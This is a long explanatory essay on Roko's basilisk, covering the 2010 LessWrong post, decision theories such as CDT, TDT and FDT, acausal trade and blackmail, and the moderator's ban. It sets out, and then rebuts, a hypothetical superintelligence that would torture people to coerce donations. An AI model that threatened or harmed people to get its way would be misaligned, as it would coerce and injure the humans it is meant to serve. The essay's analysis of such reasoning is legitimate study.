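# Roko's basilisk and its effect on the study of acausal commitments

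## Acausal decisions, commitments and information hazards

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment posted on the web forum LessWrong in July 2010. A user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and not helped to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years, and the story became a lasting joke about the people who study such questions. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The entry on the affair at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, uses the word for any information that harms the people who hear it.

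The joke about Roko's basilisk draws on a small body of work in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. One hypothesis is that ridicule, together with caution about dangerous ideas, discouraged serious work on acausal commitments, a part of that subject, and helped keep them off lists of irreversible choices.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute in 2010

LessWrong was less than a year and a half old when Roko posted. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. He seeded it with his essays from Overcoming Bias, a group blog he and Robin Hanson had been writing since late 2006. Activity peaked in 2011–13, after the ban had begun, and on its best days the site drew over 15,000 page views.

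Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff wanted to make sure that AI smarter than humans would benefit humanity. According to the notes of an interview by Karnofsky (2011), who was assessing the Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, it spent about $500,000 a year, paid four people full-time salaries, and had an income of $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. Decision theory was part of the groundwork the staff hoped to lay, and visiting fellows were revising one of the theories described below.

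People were laughing at this work before Roko's post. A month earlier, GiveWell acknowledged in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that advanced AI carried enormous risks and wrote that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", though it did not recommend the Institute to donors. The Institute's staff were also cautious about what they published. In the 2011 interview, they told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge generally useful for building AI could work directly against their mission. Their concern was about engineering, and they were also trying to publish more of their ideas in academic journals at the time.

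They hoped for a "friendly" AI, a superintelligence that people could trust to pursue good ends, so somebody had to specify those ends. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. If he knew the facts, he would ask for box B. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

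Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to require much broader agreement for positive action than for preventing something. A strange or distant extrapolation might be reason enough to prevent something. He also wanted the procedure to filter out wishes that people would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred would repudiate on reflection, the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Roko's argument was about an AI with this benevolent goal.

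### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky came to decision theory through the same project, since people who do not understand how an agent ought to choose may build one whose behaviour they cannot foresee. The standard academic theory is causal decision theory (CDT), on which an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. The prisoner's dilemma makes trouble for it. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs to the first player:

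| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $10 | $0 |
| First player defects | $15 | $1 |

The second player's payoffs mirror the first's. Suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same memories and way of thinking. Both know that they will make the same move, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation looks like the obvious choice.

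A CDT agent still defects. Nothing she does can affect the other room, so she gives her copy some probability *p* of cooperating and holds *p* fixed whichever way she chooses. Cooperating is then worth 10*p* dollars on average, while defecting is worth 15*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 4*p* + 1 dollars, which is above zero for every possible *p*. Her copy reasons the same way, and each of them leaves with $1.

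*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) shows where the calculation goes wrong. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, whatever made the two players alike has an arrow to each of their decisions. A CDT agent treats her act as an intervention from outside, so before weighing it she cuts all the arrows that lead into her own decision, which removes her only link to the copy.

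It is often right to cut the link between a choice and its causes. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum. Gum gives some protection, so 89 per cent of carriers who chew it die, compared with 99 per cent of carriers who do not. Chewers as a group die young because so many of them carry the gene, but it would be a mistake to give up gum for that reason. Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory under which an agent chews the gum and still cooperates with its copy.

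Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of every copy or accurate model of her decision procedure. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains the idea with two pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian one shows, even though no signal has passed between the planets, because both displays depend on the same fact of arithmetic.

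A TDT agent likewise sees her own decision as the output of a computation that her copy is also running. She therefore adds a point to the diagram for that output, with an arrow to each player's move, and makes her choice there. If the computation yields "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets $10; if it yields "defect", both defect and she gets $1, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky's one-sentence statement of the rule begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The gene for throat abscesses does not run or model her reasoning, so she still chews gum.

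Cooperating can still be the better choice if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player's reasoning leads to the same move as hers with probability *q*, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth 10*q* and defecting 15 − 14*q*, so she should cooperate if *q* is above 0.625. Against a stranger whose reasoning has no connection with hers, she defects, as a CDT agent would. Her choice therefore depends on how closely the two minds match and whether she has good reason to think they do.

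Updateless theories began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she made her observations, even when those observations now favour another act. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks for $100, and on tails it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on heads. An updateless agent who sees heads still pays. According to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a TDT agent does not.

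### Trade, blackmail and commitment without contact

This kind of reasoning is acausal. The agent bases her decision on how it correlates with the decisions of agents she cannot physically affect, or on how those agents predict it.

Acausal trade is mutually beneficial cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart ever to exchange a signal or check what the other has done. The people of the first want there to be gardens everywhere, even in places they will never see, and the people of the second want the same for libraries. If each side can work out how the other reasons, the first may build some libraries at home because it expects that the second, reasoning in the same way, is planting gardens.

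Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because its target predicts the threatener, with no communication between them. In the Alignment Forum entry's example, Bob is a program that will not exist until after Alice has decided whether to leave him a large sum of money. He will do things she likes if she leaves the money and things she dislikes if she does not. Alice has read his source code and is certain that he will run one day, so just knowing what he would do puts pressure on her to pay.

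Whether Bob would carry out his threat depends on the decision theory he follows. If he follows CDT, he will see that carrying it out would waste resources, because Alice has already decided and no reward or punishment can change that. Alice can read this in his code and keep her money. If he follows TDT, he could reason that Alice has, in effect, been running a copy of him in her head, so their decisions are linked as in the game against the copy. The same reasoning that lets two distant agents cooperate seems to let one extort the other.

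In his July 2010 reply to Roko, which the Alignment Forum entry reproduces, Yudkowsky called it obvious that one should engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally.

An acausal commitment is a policy an agent binds herself to because of how agents she cannot physically affect will predict or mirror it. Ignoring blackmail is one example. Alice might resolve, before she opens Bob's code, never to give in to blackmail. If Bob predicts this correctly, he has nothing to gain by punishing her. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more everyday version, in which a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so he threatens only people he expects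 to pay and leaves alone anyone who has made herself unable to pay.

Such a policy is useful only if it is hard to revoke, as a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb illustrates. A reliable predictor sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would take both. A CDT agent reasons that the contents can no longer change, takes both boxes, and typically gets $1,000. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a player who can irrevocably resolve, before the predictor makes her forecast, to take only the opaque box. Even CDT recommends that resolution, because it causes the predictor to put the million in. Once the money is there, the player would prefer to break the resolution and take the extra $1,000. But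 if the player could break it, a good predictor would have predicted this and left the opaque box empty.

Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational, which proves nothing about how to reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which introduced TDT's successor, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reply that the predictor cares only about which boxes the player will take, not how the player reasons. They add that an agent who follows their theory needs no binding precommitments, since she can adopt the best disposition at the moment of decision. It seems to me that she is still bound, but by her disposition instead of a precommitment.

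The predictor now relies on the agent's whole way of deciding, which she can do only if nobody will change it after she makes her forecast. The *Reframing* post goes further and suggests that people on LessWrong were never doing decision theory in the usual sense and that "commitment theory" would be a better name.

Binding oneself can also go badly. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, so an opponent who sees the blindfold does best to give way. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they crash. Later writers used the term "commitment race" for a contest in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does.

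An irreversible choice is a decision that later generations or later AI systems cannot undo without unacceptable sacrifice. Many commitments are reversible, and a person may abandon a private resolution within a week. A commitment that somebody builds into a powerful, long-lived AI is more likely to be irreversible, because what makes it credible to a distant predictor also stops anyone from revoking it. The AI might even bind itself. Yudkowsky argued that a CDT agent that could rewrite its own code would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

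A reply in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, evidently by Yudkowsky, describes another way to lose something permanently. A small group whose reasoning is unlike everyone else's can sometimes defect without many others defecting for the same reason. Once its members build an AI that reasons as a much larger group does, they may have lost that independence. Adding random noise would not restore it, since everyone else in the larger group could think of the same trick. The writer concluded that if "uncorrelation" is a nonrenewable resource, programmers should be careful not to use it up. He called his understanding shaky and compared the subject to throwing the steering wheel out of the window during a game of chicken.

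### Information that harms

Yudkowsky treated Roko's post as a potential information hazard. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

Much of the information the definition covers helps people harm others. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, which may be all that a capable team needs. Reading such information does not harm the reader, and the reason to keep it secret is that someone else might read it and use it to do harm.

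Other information harms the person who learns it. After Stalin's wife died in 1932, two doctors who knew the real cause refused to sign a false death certificate and were later executed. In 1997 a flashing scene in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital. Bad news can make people miserable even when it changes nothing else. If the basilisk worked, it would belong with these cases, for a reason Bostrom gives in his remarks on ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer has no hold over a target who is unaware of the threat, and gains one when she learns of it. The vocabulary remains unsettled. In a 2022 post listed on the *Information Hazards* page at GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong, Yudkowsky asked people not to use "infohazard" for information that is collectively destructive.

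The definition covers only true information, so an unsound argument seems to fall outside it. But Bostrom gives an example in which true information harms someone through a false belief he already holds. A man who believes he must obey every line of a certain scripture learns that one line tells him to drink sea water. In the same way, a bad argument can frighten someone who already accepts its premises.

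Bostrom also describes a risk that affects researchers more than readers. Some topics attract crackpots, and serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking flaky, leaving important questions without the most capable researchers. This resembles a chilling effect, in which people avoid researching or saying something because they fear sanction, ridicule or harm, though nothing formally stops them. Bostrom presents this risk as a possibility and does not estimate how common it is. He adds that researchers who stay in such a field may protect themselves with heavy formalism, which crackpots find hard to imitate. The field might therefore keep producing papers while neglecting important questions.

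## Roko's argument of July 2010 and why it fails

Roko's argument grew out of a complaint about how generosity hurts the giver. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted on LessWrong on 22 July 2010, he considered what happens to people who give most of their income to the charities that do the most good. The money helps billions of people too slightly for them to notice, but the giver's friends, partner and children notice because they lose by it, and they have a reason to retaliate. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why small interest groups often defeat the general public in politics.

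Roko called this penalty the altruist's burden. He thought it fell heavily on people who worked to reduce existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future), because their acquaintances also found the cause weird. He wrote that his relations with his family had suffered, and that somebody "vitally important" in the field had a partner who wanted that person to do less.

On 23 July he followed this with "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but passages survive in the Alignment Forum entry and in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki's editors are openly scornful of LessWrong. The trick depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. On this view, a donor who buys a lottery ticket will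 win in some branch. If she has firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research, one version of her gives a fortune and the others lose only the price of a ticket. A commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

Roko proposed the lottery ticket as a remedy, and the basilisk was one more reason to need it. He raised the possibility that a future AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat of punishment would push people to give more, making a good future more likely. He thought an AI with CEV as its goal might make this precommitment if it reasoned acausally.

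People who had ignored the risks would then enjoy a world of plenty, while the AI made life hell for many of those who had worked to reduce them, perhaps the less generous half. Giving more out of fear would not help, since an AI that could frighten people into giving would have more reason to threaten them. The AI would be most likely to target people who had thought about the argument, because they could better simulate its reasoning. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

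He added that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about it to the point of "terrible nightmares". Roko is the only source for this. If it is true, it shows that the idea could frighten someone who already accepted its premises, and that it was older than the post. According to the RationalWiki article, people at the Institute were already discussing something like the basilisk that July, and Roko was an intern there.

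### The argument in steps

The case of Alice, who acts first, and Bob, who comes later and whose code she knows, makes the structure easier to see. In Roko's version Alice is a donor in 2010 and Bob is the superintelligence. The argument then runs:

1. People will one day build Bob, whose goal is humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
2. Bob would prefer to have existed sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day and he could have saved many of them. Alice's money would have helped.
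3. Bob takes account of how his decisions correlate with those of people who predict him, as a TDT agent does.
4. Alice can predict Bob well enough for his decision to make a difference to hers.
5. If Alice expects Bob to punish her for keeping her money, she will give it.
6. Bob's goal allows him to hurt Alice if this does enough good for other people.
7. Therefore Bob will punish Alice if she understood all this and kept her money.

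Roko argued against building an AI with this goal and did not urge anyone to pay. He thought an AI that tortured its own supporters would be a disaster by human standards. A commenter named Gerard objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Institute instead of bringing in donations. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed changing the AI's goal from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

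Many later retellings reversed this conclusion. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger explained the mistake by noting that someone who holds that P implies Q may be arguing either for Q or, because Q is unacceptable, against P. Roko held that building Bob implied the torture of donors, and he used this as a reason not to build Bob.

### Whether Bob would carry out the threat

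The most obvious objection to other LessWrong users was that punishment would be pointless, since Alice has already made her choice by the time Bob exists. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he discussed the argument on Reddit in 2014.

This objection is decisive for a CDT agent, but Yudkowsky admitted that it is much weaker for anyone who rejects CDT. A CDT agent declines to punish for the same reason that it defects against its own copy, and anyone who thinks two copies should cooperate has already rejected that reasoning. Most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore also challenges to the simplest reply to Roko.

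Yudkowsky next objected that Bob could bluff. Bob only needs Alice to believe that he will punish her. If she believes it and pays, he gets his money whether or not he would have hurt her, and if she still refuses, hurting her earns him nothing. He therefore does best if people expect a punishment that he never carries out, much as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by convincing the other player that she will cooperate and then defecting.

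Two players who both want to cooperate can try to overcome this problem by making their reasoning easy for each other to check. Alice has no such motive, because the more reliably she can tell a sincere Bob from a bluffing one, the more reason Bob has to be sincere. She therefore does better to stay ignorant. This objection does not depend on CDT, but it fails if Alice can see through a bluff, as she can in the example, where she reads Bob's code.

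### What Alice would have to know

That makes Alice's knowledge of Bob the most important premise. Yudkowsky attacked it in his original reply to Roko. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article by the anthropologist Beth Singler, dates the reply to 24 July 2010. He wrote, in capitals, that only people who think in sufficient detail about a superintelligence considering blackmail can give it a motive to carry out the blackmail. He doubted that anybody foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and was not sure that he did himself. By 2014 he was more definite, writing that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" could arrange to become a victim of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

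Imagining an AI that punishes people does not create the link that the argument needs. Suppose Alice pictures a Bob who tortures donors. She has never seen his code, so she would have pictured him the same way even if the real Bob were going to leave everybody alone. He therefore cannot change her expectation by deciding to punish. Yudkowsky's two calculators agree because they work out the same sum, but nothing comparable connects a real superintelligence with a donor's guess about it.

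In 2010 Alice had very little to read about how Bob would decide. Nobody had a design for Bob, and even timeless decision theory (TDT) was unfinished, since Yudkowsky's paper on it left the formal statement of the algorithm for later. The RationalWiki article compares a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human.

Alice cannot rule out a bluff by reasoning about intelligent agents in general. A defender of Roko could reply that she does not need Bob's code, because perhaps any sufficiently intelligent agent in his position would see the advantage of punishing, and she can follow that reasoning as well as he can. But Bob can see the advantage of bluffing by the same reasoning, so Alice would have to know what he in particular would do.

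This objection still holds if one rejects CDT, because TDT itself requires the link between the two decisions. It seems the strongest of the technical objections to the argument as Roko made it, but it is weaker against a similar argument about two AIs that can inspect each other's code. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described.

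Roko's argument also requires Bob to know about Alice. If she is still alive when people build him, he can find out what she gave. If she is dead, he would have to punish a simulation of her, reconstructed from records that mostly no longer exist. The threat would then influence her only if she regarded the simulation's suffering as her own. Some people on LessWrong did hold that view of personal identity, but someone who doesn't has little to fear for herself.

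### Whether Bob would want to

Another set of objections concerns Bob's goal. Yudkowsky argued that torture and threats of torture are contrary to ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not be "friendly". The definition of CEV supports him, since the procedure excludes wishes that people would disown and requires broad agreement before it acts. Humanity seems unlikely to broadly agree, after thinking the matter over, to torture people for giving only half their income to a good cause.

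Roko answered by calling the AI utilitarian. If Bob's arrival one day earlier would save 150,000 lives, an AI that cared only about total welfare might think this justified the suffering of a few thousand donors. But many people reject that kind of trade, and Roko would have had to show that they would accept it on reflection.

Yudkowsky later wrote, in a comment quoted in the RationalWiki article, that the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it to exist was about zero. He added that if he ever expected a particular design to do so, he "would just build a different AI instead". Roko had recommended the same thing, but the two men disagreed about whether CEV was such a design.

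Appealing to Bob's benevolence avoids any dispute about decision theory, but it gives Alice a reason not to fear only benevolent AIs. An AI with some other goal might also prefer to have existed sooner, and it might be willing to torture. Yudkowsky later said he had seen immediately that the part about CEV was wrong, and that he deleted the post because he feared some unknown variant might work.

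The science fiction writer Charles Stross questioned whether Alice's money would matter. If people build a simple "seed" AI that then improves itself over many generations, people alive today have at most an indirect role in creating the final version. Stross compared holding them responsible to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants. This is a good argument about blame, but Roko's Bob punishes people to influence them, whether or not they deserve it. Because Alice's role is indirect, Bob gains less from her donation, but he still gains something.

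### Paying and refusing, with numbers

Even if Bob could make a credible threat and had no scruples, he would still need Alice to be someone who pays. Suppose that paying costs her 10 units and gains Bob 10, that his punishment would cost her 100, and that carrying it out would cost him 1. Each of them follows a policy:

| | Bob punishes anyone who refuses | Bob punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |
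| Alice refuses | Alice −100, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Alice's policy is to pay when she expects punishment, Bob does well to be an agent who punishes. She pays him 10, and he never has to carry out the punishment. If her policy is to refuse whatever she expects, he would lose 1 by being an agent who punishes and gain nothing, so he does better to leave her alone, and she loses nothing. As long as Bob adjusts to her policy, Alice is 10 units better off refusing than paying. This comparison doesn't assume CDT, since Bob is choosing between whole policies, as an updateless agent does.

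The result changes if Alice adjusts to Bob instead. Suppose he will punish anyone who refuses, whatever she does. Alice then loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she pays. Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could gain by changing policy alone: Alice pays and Bob would punish refusal, or Alice refuses and Bob punishes nobody. In 2010 Yudkowsky called ignoring all acausal blackmail the "obvious equilibrium". It is certainly better for Alice, but we cannot conclude from the numbers alone that two clever agents would arrive at it. The fact that Alice acts first does not help either, because she acts on a prediction of what Bob will do.

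Refusing also protects Alice only if Bob can tell that she would refuse. Suppose he cannot tell her policy from other people's and thinks that a fraction *r* of them would give in to a threat. Punishing everyone who refuses is then worth 10*r* − (1 − *r*), or 11*r* − 1, per person, which is above zero whenever *r* is more than 1/11, about 9 per cent. Because Bob loses much less by punishing someone than he gains when someone gives in, a small minority who give in can make the threat worthwhile, and those who refuse are punished as a result.

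In a later comment quoted in the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky described a way to respond to someone who seems immovably committed to an unfair demand. Two players can share $10 only if they agree on a split, and one of them insists on $6. The other considers $5 fair, so he accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done at least as well by asking for $5.

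In the example with Alice, Bob is fairly owed nothing, so under the same rule she would pay with a probability below one in eleven, and the threat would lose him money on average. Yudkowsky expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every such case, but he gave no proof of the rule.

### A blackmailer who cannot back down

Yudkowsky and Soares tested refusal on the mechanical blackmail, a case Soares and Fallenstein had described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1 million. Once started, the program stops only if the victim sends the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can predict the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter telling her that the program is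 running.

The objection that carrying out a threat is pointless does not apply here, because the program will carry out the threat by itself, leaving the blackmailer no later decision to make. A CDT agent who receives the letter compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1 million and pays. The blackmailer foresees this, so she starts the program. CDT agents would buy a device that bound them in advance to refuse, but without one they are easy to blackmail.

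An agent who follows functional decision theory, TDT's successor, refuses to pay even with the letter in her hand. She reasons that if her way of deciding led her to pay, the blackmailer would have predicted it and started the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer predicts that and never starts the program. A perfect predictor therefore never sends her a letter.

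Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose that 0.09 per cent of the time she wrongly predicts that a victim who would refuse is going to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The agent refuses, even in the rare case where the letter arrives by mistake and refusing costs her $1 million. The balance tips at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and above that she pays. (For the case in which she pays, the paper gives an error rate of 0.011 per cent, evidently a slip for 0.11 per cent. At 0.11 per cent refusing costs $1,100 on average, but at 0.011 per cent it costs only $110.)

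The agent should therefore refuse to pay if the chance of suffering the harm anyway is less than the cost of paying divided by the harm. For Alice, with a cost of 10 and a harm of 100, the limit is 10 per cent. If the threatened harm is a billion times worse than paying, the limit falls to one in a billion. Refusing is a good defence against moderate threats from good predictors, but a weaker one against threats of almost unlimited harm, because even a tiny chance of a mistake then matters.

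### What nobody has proved

A decision theory can succeed in a few examples without resisting blackmail in general. CDT itself does well in another example from the same paper. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not. So if she receives the letter and pays, the rumour is false.

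An agent who follows evidential decision theory, CDT's main academic rival, chooses whichever act would be the best news, and so pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. But the same CDT agent pays the mechanical blackmailer, so whether an agent resists can depend on how the blackmailer sets up the threat.

According to the Alignment Forum entry, no one has formally solved decision theory or defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but no one has formally shown that TDT, updateless decision theory or any similar theory gives in to blackmail either. The entry adds that if one of these theories did give in, that would be evidence that it was not the right theory. This is a reasonable standard for judging a theory, but it doesn't prove that any existing theory meets the standard.

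The difficulty arises partly because an agent that can bind itself to keep a costly promise can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat. Yudkowsky's rule of accepting every beneficial trade and ignoring all blackmail requires a way to tell trades from blackmail. If Bob won't help Alice unless she pays, he may be offering her a trade or threatening to withhold help he would otherwise have given. The difference depends on what he would have done if he had no hope of influencing her, and a proof would have to define that.

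Yudkowsky and Soares also make the broader claim that functional decision theory matches or beats its rivals in all "fair" problems, meaning those where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. This claim has a similar difficulty, and they admit that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, but Fiona is always punished and other agents may not be.

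None of this makes Roko's argument sound, because all its premises must hold, including the one about what Alice knows. The missing theorem matters more for future AIs that might be able to read each other's code.

### The likeness to Pascal's wager

The conclusion is improbable because it depends on all six premises being true. If each premise had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the probability of all six being true would be less than 2 per cent. This did not reassure some readers, because a 2 per cent chance of an enormous harm still amounts to an enormous expected harm.

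The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God in much the same way. Believers who turn out to be wrong have, in the words of The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, "led a good life and lost little", while unbelievers who turn out to be wrong face eternal damnation. Since any finite loss is negligible compared with an infinite one, Pascal concluded that even a small chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe. A frightened donor reasons similarly if she gives because the probability of the basilisk multiplied by the harm it threatens exceeds the cost of giving. Some months after his post, Roko put the probability of harming oneself with such ideas at roughly 1 in 500. At that probability, giving would look worthwhile if the punishment were more than 500 times as bad as the cost of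 giving.

The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky similarly argued that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. If an AI that would torture Alice for keeping her money is as likely as one that would torture her for giving it, the two threats cancel out.

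The opposing threats cancel exactly only if their probabilities are equal, and Roko had some reason to think his AI was more likely. The Singularity Institute wanted to build a friendly AI and was still discussing CEV as the AI's goal, while nobody was trying to build the opposite. Even so, Roko eventually accepted the objection. According to the RationalWiki article, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and said that it failed for the same reason.

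Pascal promises heaven to those who believe, while Roko's AI offers donors only an escape from punishment. That punishment is vast but finite, so it does not automatically outweigh every sacrifice, and the sacrifice is much larger than Pascal's because the AI demands all of a donor's disposable income. But it is easier to give money than to change a belief. Pascal's gambler has to persuade himself that God exists, whereas Alice could pay Bob even if she thought the idea absurd.

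Pascal's gambler also has no say in whether God exists, whereas Bob will exist only if people build him, and Roko advised them to build something else. The gambler can't affect how God treats unbelievers either, since the God of the wager damns them whether or not the threat ever influenced them. But Bob would punish people only to get them to pay, so if he can tell that Alice never would have paid, he has no reason to hurt her.

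## The deletion and the five-year ban on LessWrong

Readers raised many objections in the comments under Roko's post, and Yudkowsky deleted them along with the post. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he did so within four hours. Roko posted on 23 July 2010 and Yudkowsky's reply is dated 24 July, so the deletion probably came on the 24th, depending on the time zone.

### The reply, the notice and Roko's departure

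Yudkowsky first scolded Roko in public, calling him an idiot and the post stupid, and complaining that he was clever enough to have a dangerous thought but not to keep quiet about it. He said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. He knew this would sound strange to outsiders, but he thought people should be extremely cautious about such a risk.

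He also wrote that any acausal trade that might be worth having was the sort of thing "you leave up to an FAI", meaning a friendly AI. Such an AI could probably also cancel out the effects of whatever people had done under a real threat, which would leave blackmailers with no motive. This amounts to a general policy that people should make no acausal commitments of their own and wait for a trustworthy superintelligence to decide. Although a superintelligence would understand the subject better, somebody must first choose how it reasons about agents it cannot affect, and that choice may itself be an irreversible commitment.

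Yudkowsky wrote in the deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, which he hoped was the case. He told users to stop discussing the topic and said he would ban further comments on it. He ended with "KILLTHREAD", a word from the older mailing list SL4.

LessWrong had no written policy defining the banned topic, and users had openly discussed similar ideas before. In March 2010 Stuart Armstrong had posted there about acausal blackmail as an implication of TDT, which Yudkowsky had described at a Singularity Institute workshop.

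Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He had posted so much that his deletions account for many of the gaps in LessWrong's archive from that time. By 7 December he was back, announcing the finalists of a $100 contest for an article on efficient charity, but he had come to regret the whole subject, writing, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He even regretted the link that had first led him to think about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits.

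A comment in *Best career models for doing research?*, a thread Kaj Sotala started that December, also appears to be Roko's. The writer had spent five years learning about the future, partly at the Institute and in Oxford, and thought the knowledge had not been worth the time. He agreed that people who knew more should keep it to themselves, because releasing it would do more harm than good.

Supporters of the ban could cite Roko's change of mind. One commenter took it as evidence that Yudkowsky was right, but noted that Roko seemed to have changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky, so his opinion was not independent. The comment in the careers thread is also closer to the altruist's burden than to the basilisk. Its main complaints are that most people are selfish and irrational, and that anyone who tries to help them bears the whole burden.

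### Protests and a threat

Users soon argued about the deletion in LessWrong's open thread for July 2010. One wanted the post restored and did not blame Roko for removing the rest of his work. Another argued that, given the stakes, a post was almost certainly not worth keeping if it raised the chance of an AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a per cent. A third replied that nobody could estimate such a change in probability, or even tell whether it was positive or negative, and that deleting posts made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs", which might make a bad outcome more likely.

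One critic wondered what would stop people who reasoned this way from killing a million others because of a probability estimate. The critic had a backup of every deleted comment and asked whether the community would now send assassins. Someone replied that this was exactly why the deletion was a mistake, since it led people to believe wrongly that Yudkowsky and his supporters were more dangerous than AI.

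Some people who knew the argument took Yudkowsky's side and urged others to stop reading the thread. A user who had not seen the post inferred that its readers must have agreed it was dangerous, because otherwise they would have reposted it everywhere, as users of the website Digg had once done with a leaked copy-protection key. This inference was reasonable in July, when few people had read the post, but it became weaker as more people found the argument and thought it silly.

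By December users had learned that the moderators were also removing comments without telling the people who wrote them. In the careers thread, one user described wondering why nobody had answered their comment about Roko's post. They had said in the comment that if it went too far, they would rather edit it than lose it. They discovered the deletion only by checking that comment, and didn't know whether others had been deleted too. People who can't tell which comments a moderator will remove have a reason to avoid the whole area, including parts that nobody has banned.

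In about late October 2010, a user called waitingforgodel protested by threatening to raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent every time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. The user planned to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, promoting a law that would appeal to conservatives and make an unfriendly AI more likely to be built before a friendly one. On 10 December, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is the site's points system), waitingforgodel reported that Yudkowsky had censored a post and that existential risk had gone up 20 minutes later.

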